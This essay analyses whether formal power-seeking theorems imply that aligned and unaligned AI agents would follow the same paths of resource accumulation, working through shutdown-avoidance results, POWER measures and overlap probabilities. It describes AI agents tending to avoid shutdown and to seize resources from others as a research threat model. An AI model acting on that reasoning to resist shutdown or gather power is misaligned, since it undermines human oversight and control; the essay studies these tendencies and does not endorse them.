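# Do power-seeking theorems show that an aligned and an unaligned AI would accumulate power in the same way?

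## What is being asked, and why does it matter for aligned AI?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reason to seek many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a football club both benefit from money, health and time. Writers on AI safety apply the thesis to artificial agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. They argue that a capable agent with almost any aim would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Since 2016, researchers have expressed parts of this argument mathematically in results known as power-seeking theorems.

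People usually cite the theorems to warn that an AI system with the wrong aims may compete with humans for control of the world. But the same premise also gives some reason for hope. An aligned AI pursues what its human principals (the people it acts for) want, and an unaligned AI has a final goal that conflicts with what they want. If all agents need much the same means, the aligned AI should gather them about as fast as the unaligned one, and people need not lose ground. Do the theorems show that the two would build up power in nearly the same way, or only that their first few steps would coincide?

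### Final goals and convergent means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the standard example of a machine that fetches coffee. The machine has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

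The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to argue that AI systems would tend to seek power. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced system, and defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, uses the example of a chess robot. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so by its own standard it should try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It should also want more space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

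The usual statement of the thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). He argues that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" for these, since it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people file their tax returns, which averts trouble whatever else they want from life, but they don't have a drive to file them.

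Bostrom placed two relevant limits on the thesis. First, he thought we could predict an agent's pursuit of convergent values, but "not the specific actions" it would take to pursue them. Second, his strongest case for unlimited resource gathering concerns an agent without serious rivals. When an agent may face others of similar power, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for gathering resources in ways not yet fully understood. This second limit applies to an aligned and an unaligned agent in the same world, because they are rivals of this kind.

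Tarsney cites two recent sceptics of the thesis as applied to power in general, Gallow and Thorstad. He finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it can predict much behaviour.

### A small world with two agents in it

Most of the theorems describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as a reward when it visits the state. The reward function represents the agent's final goal.

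Suppose a robot is at an empty workbench. It can go to a hand press, which makes paperclips slowly, or to a generator room. From the generator room, it can go to a wire mill, which makes paperclips quickly, or to a furnace, which makes diamonds. Once it reaches the press, the mill or the furnace, it stays there. There are five states, and every move always succeeds.

Now give the robot a final goal. A paperclip agent earns 1 for each step at the mill, ½ for each step at the press and 0 anywhere else. A diamond agent earns 1 for each step at the furnace and nothing elsewhere. Rewards that lie further off usually count for less: a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. For the paperclip agent the two plans are then worth

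- press: ½γ + ½γ² + ½γ³ + … = γ / 2(1 − γ)
- generator room, then mill: γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ² / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the press is worth 4.5 and the mill 8.1, so the agent should go through the generator room. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. Under their optimal policies, both agents go from the bench to the generator room, then the paperclip agent goes to the mill and the diamond agent to the furnace. Neither earns anything in the generator room, but both go there to reach a place where they do, which is a simple example of instrumental convergence.

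The generator's usefulness alone doesn't guarantee this agreement. If γ is lowered to 0.4, the press is worth about 0.33 to the paperclip agent and the mill about 0.27, so the agent, now more impatient, settles at the press. Going to the generator room would still be far better for it than standing idle at the bench, but the press is better still. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with air fares. A $20,000 ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but it is a poor choice if someone else sells the trip for $400. To show that a step is convergent, one has to show that it beats the alternatives for most goals, not just that it beats doing nothing.

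Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The hope about aligned AI depends on a longer stretch of behaviour, the accumulation path, which is the sequence of actions and holdings by which an agent gathers resources before it spends them on its final goal. That path is a single move in the robot's world, but for an agent in a real economy it might involve many thousands of decisions about what to build, whom to trade with and how much risk to bear, and two agents could choose differently at any of them.

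### Why an aligned agent would have to keep pace

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things that humans like. He took the argument for this from Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then all hundred parties are in the same position. Each group should therefore end up with as much as the AI, and the humans together with 99%.

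The argument depends on the step "as good at acquiring influence as the AI is", which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a counterpart plan that wins them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one the opponent could have used, and it doesn't imply theft or spying. In support of the assumption, Christiano observed that much influence comes from controlling resources, and that an aligned AI could copy exactly how an unaligned one gains them, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

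Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. An unaligned agent that wants paperclips may not need this flexibility, because it knows what it wants and can turn iron into paperclips as soon as doing so serves that goal. Humans, as Christiano stressed, do not yet know what they want in the long run. They disagree, and they may change their minds as they learn more. If iron is used up on what people think best in one decade, it is not available to people who later think otherwise. So an aligned agent has to build up its principals' position and leave the final use open. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said that one natural approach for such an agent is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user afterwards. Even an agent that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that serves many different long-term goals.

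Instrumental convergence bears on that last idea. If the strategy that serves many goals is nearly the same as the one that serves paperclips, the aligned agent loses little by staying flexible. If the two differ, flexibility may slow the aligned agent's growth, and small differences compound. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that the humans' 99% grows by 4% a year and the AI's 1% by 5%. After a century the AI holds about 2.6% of the total, and after roughly 480 years it holds half. Over a long period, then, "about as well" has to mean something fairly exact.

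Christiano called the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, though he did not think it was strictly true. Much of his post describes ways it could fail, and he and his readers went on to dispute them.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that an aligned and an unaligned agent "would both seek power" may mean any of the following:

- (a) Both agents would find resources useful.
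- (b) Both agents, starting in the same position, would take the same early steps.
- (c) Both agents would follow near-identical accumulation paths, up to the point where they start to spend on their final goals.

For example, suppose two friends, Maya and Jonas, leave school in the same town with the same small savings. Maya wants to be a surgeon and Jonas wants to own a restaurant. Money would help both of them, so (a) is true. But Maya borrows money to go to university, while Jonas works in a kitchen and saves. Their first steps differ, so (b) is false.

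Now suppose the university demands a deposit that Maya cannot pay, and no kitchen will take Jonas without a certificate that costs about as much. The only employer hiring is a warehouse, so both spend a year there, working the same shifts and saving the same wage. This makes (b) true. Maya then pays her deposit and goes into debt for a decade while she trains and finally gets a licence to operate. Jonas gets his certificate, then second-hand ovens, a lease and the trust of a few suppliers. Both are still accumulating the means to their goals, but neither could do much with what the other has. So (c) is false, and no one could have told that from their year of identical behaviour in the warehouse.

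Bostrom's thesis supports the claim that both agents would find resources useful, but his remark about specific actions shows that he did not mean it to settle which steps they take. Similarly, according to Arbital, the best policies for making paperclips and for making diamonds are not identical, but both probably fall inside a broad class such as "transport matter and energy efficiently". The broader the class, the harder it is to find a better plan outside it. "Acquire resources" is so general that a better plan outside it is hard to imagine, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is specific enough that some other plan very likely beats it. A whole accumulation path, with its order of purchases and its particular holdings, is far more specific than the pickaxe plan.

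### From most goals to two goals

The theorems about most goals also show only that a step *s* is optimal for at least half of the goals in a set. The hope for aligned AI requires *s* to be optimal for two specific goals, the aligned agent's and the unaligned agent's. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as most adults being right-handed doesn't imply that Maya and Jonas both are.

The robot's world is small enough to check by hand. Three simple goals each give a reward of 1 at exactly one place: the press, the mill or the furnace. Going to the generator room first is optimal for the mill and furnace goals but not for the press goal, so most of these goals favour that step. An agent with the mill goal and an agent with the furnace goal would therefore make the same first move. If one of them had the press goal instead, their first moves would differ, even though most of the three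 goals would still favour the generator room.

Larger majorities do not remove the problem. Under Arbital's semi-formal test, a class of strategies is convergent when at least 90% of a large set of goals have their best policy inside it. The aligned agent's goal could be among the remaining 10%. Arbital gives the example of an oak tree that somebody treasures. Most of the goals this person might have had would favour felling it for timber, but the person has none of those goals and leaves it standing. To show that a particular aligned agent and a particular unaligned agent would act the same way, we need to know more, either about their goals or about a world that gives both the same best move.

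## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

For a given environment and goal, each theorem by Turner and colleagues compares the number of rearrangements of the goal that make one choice better with the number that make a rival choice better. Early drafts assumed that each state's reward came independently from the same distribution, but the version published in 2021 drops this assumption.

### An agent's options

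Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do by listing where each policy would take it. The visit distribution of a policy π from a state s records how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later steps discounted:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at step t)

If the robot starts at its workbench with γ = 0.9, goes to the generator room and then stays at the wire mill, it spends 1 unit of discounted time at the bench, 0.9 in the generator room and 8.1 at the mill. The total is 10, or 1/(1 − γ), and it is the same for every policy because a policy only changes how the time is divided among states. A policy's value for a given goal is the discounted time in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. For the paperclip agent, this gives the same 8.1 as before.

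The available visit distributions depend only on the layout and the discount rate, and the goal is a list of weights applied afterwards. Some options never matter, whatever the weights. If an agent can stay in either of two rooms, going back and forth between them can't beat staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can mostly leave them out of their comparisons.

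### How much POWER a state gives

The main example in the 2021 paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down permanently. On the left, a lobby leads to two rooms, L1 and L2. On the right, another lobby leads to R1 and R2. The agent can move between the two rooms on a side, and it can stay indefinitely in L1, R1 or R2, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1.

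Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their formal measure in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent with goal R can earn from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

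Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in shutdown always gets shutdown's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in R1 can stay there or move to R2 and stay there, so it gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. L1's POWER is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because an agent in L1 that prefers L2 can only be there every other step.

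These values depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal included rewards shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER. To claim that R1 gives more power than shutdown in a more general sense, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't depend on one particular set of goals.

Another theorem shows that reversible moves barely change a patient agent's POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Large differences in POWER therefore come from choices the agent can't quickly undo.

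### What "most goals" means

A permutation of a reward function swaps which states get which rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. In the robot's world, a goal that rewards only the mill has an orbit with five members, each rewarding a different state. The paperclip goal has two different non-zero rewards, 1 and ½, which can go to any two of the five states, so its orbit has 5 × 4 = 20 members.

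Turner and colleagues describe the comparison as a vote among the members of an orbit. Choice *a* beats choice *b* "for most goals" if, in the orbit of every reward function, at least as many members favour *a* over *b* as favour *b* over *a*. Members that favour neither don't count.

The paperclip orbit contains only 20 goals, so each can be checked by hand. At γ = 0.9, 14 of them favour going from the bench to the generator room, and 6 favour going to the press. At γ = 0.4 the split is almost the same, 13 to 7, but three goals now favour the other option, including the original paperclip goal. Thorstad and others dispute whether we can infer anything about a single agent from such a count.

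The word "most" can also mislead, because many of the comparisons are between one option and a single rival. A goal for which some third option is best counts as a tie and is left out. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of an earlier draft, Turner describes a noughts-and-crosses position with six possible moves. Rewards are random and depend on the final board. Five of the moves end the game at once, and the sixth leaves five other final boards within reach. For a patient agent, the sixth move is best for 50% of goals, and each of the others is best for 10%. The sixth move therefore beats any single rival by five to one, even though another move is best for half of all goals.

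Finally, the theorems give equal weight to every permutation in a reward function's orbit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these permutations than others. AI designers usually try to write a good reward function rather than pick one from the orbit at random.

### Why the larger set of options wins

Proposition 6.6 shows that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals, at every discount rate. A copy exists if some way of pairing off states and swapping each pair turns every undominated option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the main example, the swap exchanges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. From L1 the agent can stay put or go back and forth. From R1 it can do the same on that side, and it can also move to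 R2 and stay there.

The proof works by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose a goal gives 1 per step in L1 and L2 and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, an agent with this goal can earn 10 from L1 and nothing from R1. Swapping the rewards produces a goal that gives 1 per step in R1 and R2, so the agent can earn 10 from R1 and nothing from L1.

Something similar happens to every goal that favours L1. Write G for such a goal and G′ for its swapped version. Then:

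best from R1 under G′ ≥ best from L1 under G > best from R1 under G ≥ best from L1 under G′

The first inequality holds because everything the agent could do from L1 has a twin at R1, and the swap moves the rewards onto the twins. The middle one is the assumption that G favours L1. The last one follows from the same twin argument applied to G′, since swapping twice gives back G. So G′ favours R1. Different goals have different swapped versions, so each goal that favours L1 is paired with its own goal that favours R1, and the goals favouring L1 can never outnumber those favouring R1. The same reasoning works for averages over many goals, which is what POWER requires. Because R1 also has an option with no twin at L1, more goals favour R1 than L1 in some orbits.

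Proposition 6.9 applies the idea to actions. If the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left, then going right tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal, again at every discount rate. The two branches must also be separate, which roughly means that the agent can't undo the choice or reach either branch by another route. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces the robot's later options, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

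The copy has to match in timing as well as in layout, and Turner and colleagues admit that this kind of symmetry is hard to satisfy. The robot's workbench doesn't have it, because the press is one move away and the mill is two, so no swap of states can turn the plan of going to the press into the plan of going to the mill. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't guarantee the majority in the paperclip orbit, even though that majority exists.

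### Patience and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because it covers only agents with unlimited patience. At γ = 1 an agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so the reward it collects before settling into its final pattern of behaviour does not affect the average. Turner and colleagues describe each such pattern by a recurrent state distribution, the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. The main example has six patterns: shutdown, staying in L1, R1 or R2, alternating between the left-hand rooms, and alternating between the right-hand rooms.

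The theorem compares two sets of these patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the undominated patterns outside them, then for most goals the agent does better by ending up in the larger set. The workbench now qualifies because there are two places to settle beyond the generator room and only one at the press. The extra move no longer matters, so for most goals a patient robot goes through the generator room.

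Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. In a world with at least two states where the agent could stay forever, most goals lead an agent that maximises its average reward to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. If that given state is terminal, the agent could never leave it, so it has to avoid entering it at all. In Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player brings up a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final patterns within reach. Most goals therefore make it best to avoid the ghost for now, although most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. The corollary is much weaker when the agent can leave the state. A robot will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may well walk across that spot.

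Proposition 6.12 shows that states with more long-run patterns tend to have more POWER at γ = 1. Together with Theorem 6.13, it shows that when two actions lead to separate sets of patterns and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to offer more POWER and tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

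The results about optimal long-run behaviour apply only when γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so a move that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. The matching claim about which move is optimal was left to future work.

### How large the majority is

The 2021 results guarantee that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set of options or is indifferent. Turner and colleagues suspected that a larger imbalance in options would give a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). If the larger set contains *n* separate copies of the smaller one, then at least *n* times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orbit favours the larger set or is indifferent. The proof uses *n* swaps instead of one,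 and each swap turns a permutation that favours the smaller set into a different permutation that favours the larger.

In the eight-state example, the agent can stay forever in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2. The last three serve as copies of the shutdown option, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the orbit of every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

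The size of the majority also depends on how freely the goals can vary. Turner and Tadepalli show this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure across many rooms. Suppose a goal can assign any value to any screen, and the agent steers towards its favourite among the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, and goals that favour leaving outnumber goals that favour staying by at least roughly the same ratio. If goals can instead assign values only to four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), the guaranteed ratio falls to three to one, because the first room contains only a key.

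### Agents that don't optimise

Real agents are rarely optimal, and the second purpose of the 2022 paper was to drop the assumption that they are. Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as something that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probabilities of various outcomes. They call the procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there is a fixed permutation that turns every parameter that makes the procedure favour A over B into one that makes it favour B over A. This condition alone produces the majority, and it doesn't require the agent to choose well.

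A simplified Pac-Man game illustrates this with three outcomes: die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The numbers of assignments that favor surviving and dying are as follows.

| How the agent chooses | For surviving | For dying | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
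| Favours better outcomes, with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives just as often as one that tries to do well. An agent that ignores its utilities is always more likely to survive than not, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. The result is therefore very general, and the tendency can come from the number of outcomes alone, without any planning or pursuit of resources.

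Some procedures aren't retargetable, such as one that always chooses death, or DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, when it plays Montezuma's Revenge. DQN never picks up even the first key, so changing the values of the items doesn't affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because designers want systems they can point at many different tasks.

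The result depends on what the parameter controls. Suppose the player will die unless its first action is "down". If a procedure is retargetable over final outcomes, most parameters lead it to press "down" and live. If it is retargetable only over its immediate actions, most parameters lead it to press one of the other four buttons and die. Turner and Tadepalli regard the second kind of procedure as less worrying but also less useful.

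What counts as power also depends on what an agent knows how to do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have any given person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they imagine a world with an astronomical number of actions. One branch leads to two easily found endings. The other leads to one easily found ending and two more that each require a single exact action. An agent that knows everything has more POWER on the second branch, but an agent that has only explored for a while can do more on the first. So two agents with the same goal could disagree about which branch offers more power if one of them understands the world better.

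The theorems don't establish what goals a trained system would have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but Turner has since argued that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that pursues it. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the work to an agent that learns one of the many goals compatible with its training. They argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

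### Destinations, detours and other agents

Theorem 6.13 concerns where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't settle which actions they take to get there. The destination determines an agent's first action only if no other first action can lead to the same place.

An agent also does not always head for the state with the most POWER. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives a small world in which, under uniform rewards and at γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of goals. A row of three rooms with one-way doors would produce these figures. Going north takes the agent into the first room, from which it can reach all three, and going north-east takes it into the second, from which it can reach only the second and third. An agent that prefers the second or third room only wastes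 time by starting in the first, so going north is a detour for two-thirds of goals. The first room still has more POWER because POWER is an average over goals, and an option that only a minority want can raise that average.

An agent may also gain POWER and then give it up. Turner gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organised crime and burns the money. The clown seeks POWER by taking the money and gives it up by burning it, so whether the clown sought power has no single answer. Ordinary agents do much the same when they spend their savings. An agent that made the most POWER-seeking choice at every step might never settle on anything, which would be a poor plan for most goals. The theorems therefore predict that at certain choices, more goals will favour the branch with more options, not that agents will steadily accumulate POWER.

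Which choices are convergent depends on the agent's means. Most people who had to reach a random point on Earth quickly would start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone with a jet that could take off from anywhere would not. Going to the airport is a convergent step only for travellers without such a jet, even if everyone has the same destination.

Resources do not appear in any of the theorems. The states of an MDP are bare labels, and nothing in the mathematics identifies any of them as containing money, land or computing hardware. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents present. They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it away from others. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial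 Intelligence* (2022), makes a similar distinction. He claims to have proved reasonably broad conditions for instrumental convergence, but he only predicts that most formal objectives would push a highly intelligent AI to take over the world.

The theorems also assume that the environment responds to the agent by fixed rules, so it can include an opponent with a fixed strategy but not a rival that plans against the agent. The counts treat goals the same whether or not they are aligned with human interests. Turner and Tadepalli note that people would want a robotic map-maker with good goals to protect itself from deactivation, and the theorems apply to that robot as they do to any other agent.

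No result in either paper compares the paths of two agents. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics about which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, only as related work. The goals that form a majority in one comparison may have nothing else in common, and a different set of goals may form the majority in the next. Most distributions of goals give L1 more POWER than shutdown, and most give R1 more than L1, but Turner and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that most do both. Likewise, the majority of goals that favors the first step of a path may differ from the majority that favors the second.

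In the eight-state world, all the agents for which going right is best enter the same lobby. Leaving ties aside, half of them then go to R1 and half to R2, because the two rooms occupy equivalent positions on the map. Two of these agents with different favourite rooms therefore share exactly one move. In a larger world they might share many more, but the theorems don't guarantee any shared moves beyond the choice that the vote was about.

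## If most goals favour a step, how often will two agents both take it?

The theorems give a lower limit on the share of goals that favour a step. Call that share p. Finding how often two agents would both take the step requires drawing two goals instead of one, which the papers on power-seeking don't do. Tarsney comes closest. He defines a "random agent" as one that maximises expected utility with a randomly generated utility function. He notes that if each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, one can calculate the chance that such an agent makes any given choice or sequence of choices. He leaves that calculation to future research, and it would cover only one agent. The figures below are therefore this report's own, calculated from elementary probability.

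They treat agents as random draws from a pool of goals, but real AI systems may not resemble such draws. Turner argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that predicting bad outcomes requires a view on how an AI tends to select plans.

### One choice

If two agents' goals are drawn independently from the same pool, and each goal favours the step with probability p, both agents take it with probability p² and both refuse it with probability (1 − p)². If there are only two options, the agents act alike with probability p² + (1 − p)².

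| Share of goals that favour the step (p) | Both take it | Both act alike | Both take it, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the lowest possible chance when the two draws may depend on each other.

The 2021 theorems guarantee only p = 1/2, at which two independent agents act alike half the time. Turner and Tadepalli's later bound is stronger, at n/(n + 1), where n is the number of copies of the smaller set. Three copies give 3/4, as does the three-to-one ratio in Montezuma's Revenge, where two independent agents might both leave the first room only 56% of the time. The probability that both agents take the step reaches 90% only with 19 copies.

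The theorems count indifferent goals along with those that favour the larger set, but an indifferent agent may go either way, so p should include only the goals that strictly favour the step. Also, when there are more than two options, two agents that both refuse the step may still do different things. In Turner's noughts-and-crosses position, one move is best for half of all goals and each of the other five is best for a tenth. Two independent agents both choose the most popular move 25% of the time, and they choose the same move, popular or not, 30% of the time.

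The two agents may also have different sets of possible goals. If 99% of the unaligned agent's possible goals favour a step, but only half of the aligned agent's do, the two agents will both take it just under half the time.

The goals of an aligned and an unaligned agent are probably not independent. They conflict by definition, so learning one tells us something about the other. But if the same company trained both agents on much the same data, their goals might be more alike than two goals drawn at random.

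Suppose we know nothing about the dependence. Each agent refuses the step with probability 1 − p. In the worst case the two refusals never happen together, so at least one agent refuses with probability 2(1 − p). Both agents therefore take the step with a probability of at least

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The robot's workbench shows that this worst case can happen. Two of the robot's three simple goals, mill and furnace but not press, favour the generator room, so p is 2/3. If two agents draw their goals independently, both go to the generator room with probability 4/9. If we know that their goals differ, there are three possible pairs, and both agents go only when one has the mill goal and the other has the furnace goal. The probability then falls to 1/3, which equals 2p − 1.

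### Several choices in a row

An accumulation path contains many steps. Suppose it has k of them, and a share p of goals favours each one. At most a share k(1 − p) of goals can be against at least one of the steps. Two agents, however their goals are related, therefore take all k steps with a probability of at least

1 − 2k(1 − p).

For p = 0.99 and k = 10, this is 0.8. For p = 0.9 and k = 5 it is zero, so a 90% majority at each of five steps does not guarantee any chance that two agents will both take all five. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 over 1,000 steps, no more than one goal in 20,000 could be against any given step.

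The theorems compare the goals for and against one choice at a time. They don't show how far the goals that favour one step also favour the others, so multiplying across steps requires an extra assumption. If the steps and the agents were all independent, two agents would both take all five steps with probability 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35.

Suppose a robot drives past three depots, which stock a drill, a welder and a crane, in that order. It could have one of three goals, which need the drill and the welder, the welder and the crane, or the drill and the crane. Each stop takes time, so the robot only stops for what it needs.

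| What the goal needs | Drill depot | Welder depot | Crane depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and welder | stop | stop | pass |
| Welder and crane | pass | stop | stop |
| Drill and crane | stop | pass | stop |

At each depot, two-thirds of the goals favour stopping, but no goal favours stopping at all three. Predicting the robot's path from what most goals favour at each depot would therefore always give the wrong path. Of the three possible pairs of robots with different goals, two pairs separate at the first depot and the other pair separates at the second.

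The same thing happens in elections. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) study votes in which the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. In their smallest example, three voters fill three offices. Each votes for a Democrat in two contests and a Republican in the other, and each chooses a different contest for the Republican. The Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats.

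Brams and colleagues also found that of the roughly 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County who voted on 28 propositions in 1990, none voted for the winning side on all 28. The overlap can be small even with two votes. In 1993 the House of Representatives approved both the federal budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of its members supported both. If the two votes had been independent, more than a quarter would have.

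With larger majorities, the problem just takes more steps to appear. If there are 100 steps and each is wrong for a different 1% of goals, then 99% of goals favour each step, but none favours all 100. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their POWER comparisons of shutdown, L1 and R1. Since "most" guarantees only half of goals in each comparison, the two halves might not overlap.

An important exception appears in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a 2021 post in which Turner repeats his warning that a majority in one situation is not a majority across situations, then calls it too cautious. Suppose that for 99.99% of the variants of a goal, every death state is strictly worse than some way of staying alive. Those variants favour avoiding death wherever the agent is, provided that a better outcome is still within reach. The remaining 0.01% are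 the same variants every time, so repeating the choice doesn't shrink the majority. Two agents would both keep avoiding death with a probability of at least 0.9998, however often the choice came up.

Turner's argument applies to repeatedly refusing the same outcome. It doesn't help with choices between different ways of staying alive, and he adds that these variants won't always favour the move that formally seeks POWER.

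### A hundred places to end up

In a larger example, a robot stands at a gate. It can shut down for good or go through the gate into a hall with 99 doors, each leading to a room where it will stay forever. That makes 100 final states. The reward for each is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The robot has unlimited patience, so only the final state matters to it.

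Under these assumptions every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely, and each final state has a 1 in 100 chance of being an agent's favourite. An agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.99. Two agents with independent goals:

- both avoid shutdown with probability 0.99², or about 0.98
- choose the same final state with probability 0.01.

So both agents almost certainly go through the gate but choose different doors. Adding doors makes them more likely to both avoid shutdown and less likely to choose the same final state. With three doors, both agents avoid shutdown with probability 0.56 and choose the same final state with probability 0.25. With 999,999 doors, these probabilities are about 0.999998 and 0.000001.

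Turner argues that survival is optimal for nearly all variants of a goal in the real world because a living agent has trillions of options and a dead one has few. He is right about survival, on the model's assumptions, but if each option is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, two agents will almost never want the same one. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that increasingly retargetable agents make "increasingly similar instrumental decisions". Their examples are staying alive and leaving the first room, but two such agents may do both without having anything else in common.

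Direct opposition between the agents hardly changes the probability that both go through the gate. Suppose one agent's rewards are the other's with the signs reversed, so that the best final state for one is the worst for the other. Both avoid shutdown unless it is at the very top or very bottom of the ranking, which has a probability of 0.02. Both therefore go through the gate with probability 0.98, exactly the guaranteed minimum. They never choose the same door, but until they reach the hall they look just like two agents with unrelated goals.

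### How the layout changes the overlap

Now replace the hall with a series of forks. Beyond the gate the way splits in two, each branch splits in two again, and after seven forks there are 128 rooms. Given that both agents go through the gate, each room is equally likely to be either agent's favourite. They turn the same way at the first fork with probability 1/2, at both of the first two with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of further shared steps is

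1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/128 = 127/128.

Even with twenty forks, which lead to more than a million rooms, the expected number of forks at which two agents take the same branch is below one. If each fork had ten branches instead of two, it would be below 1/9. The branches at each fork are equivalent, so the only step that most goals favour is the one through the gate.

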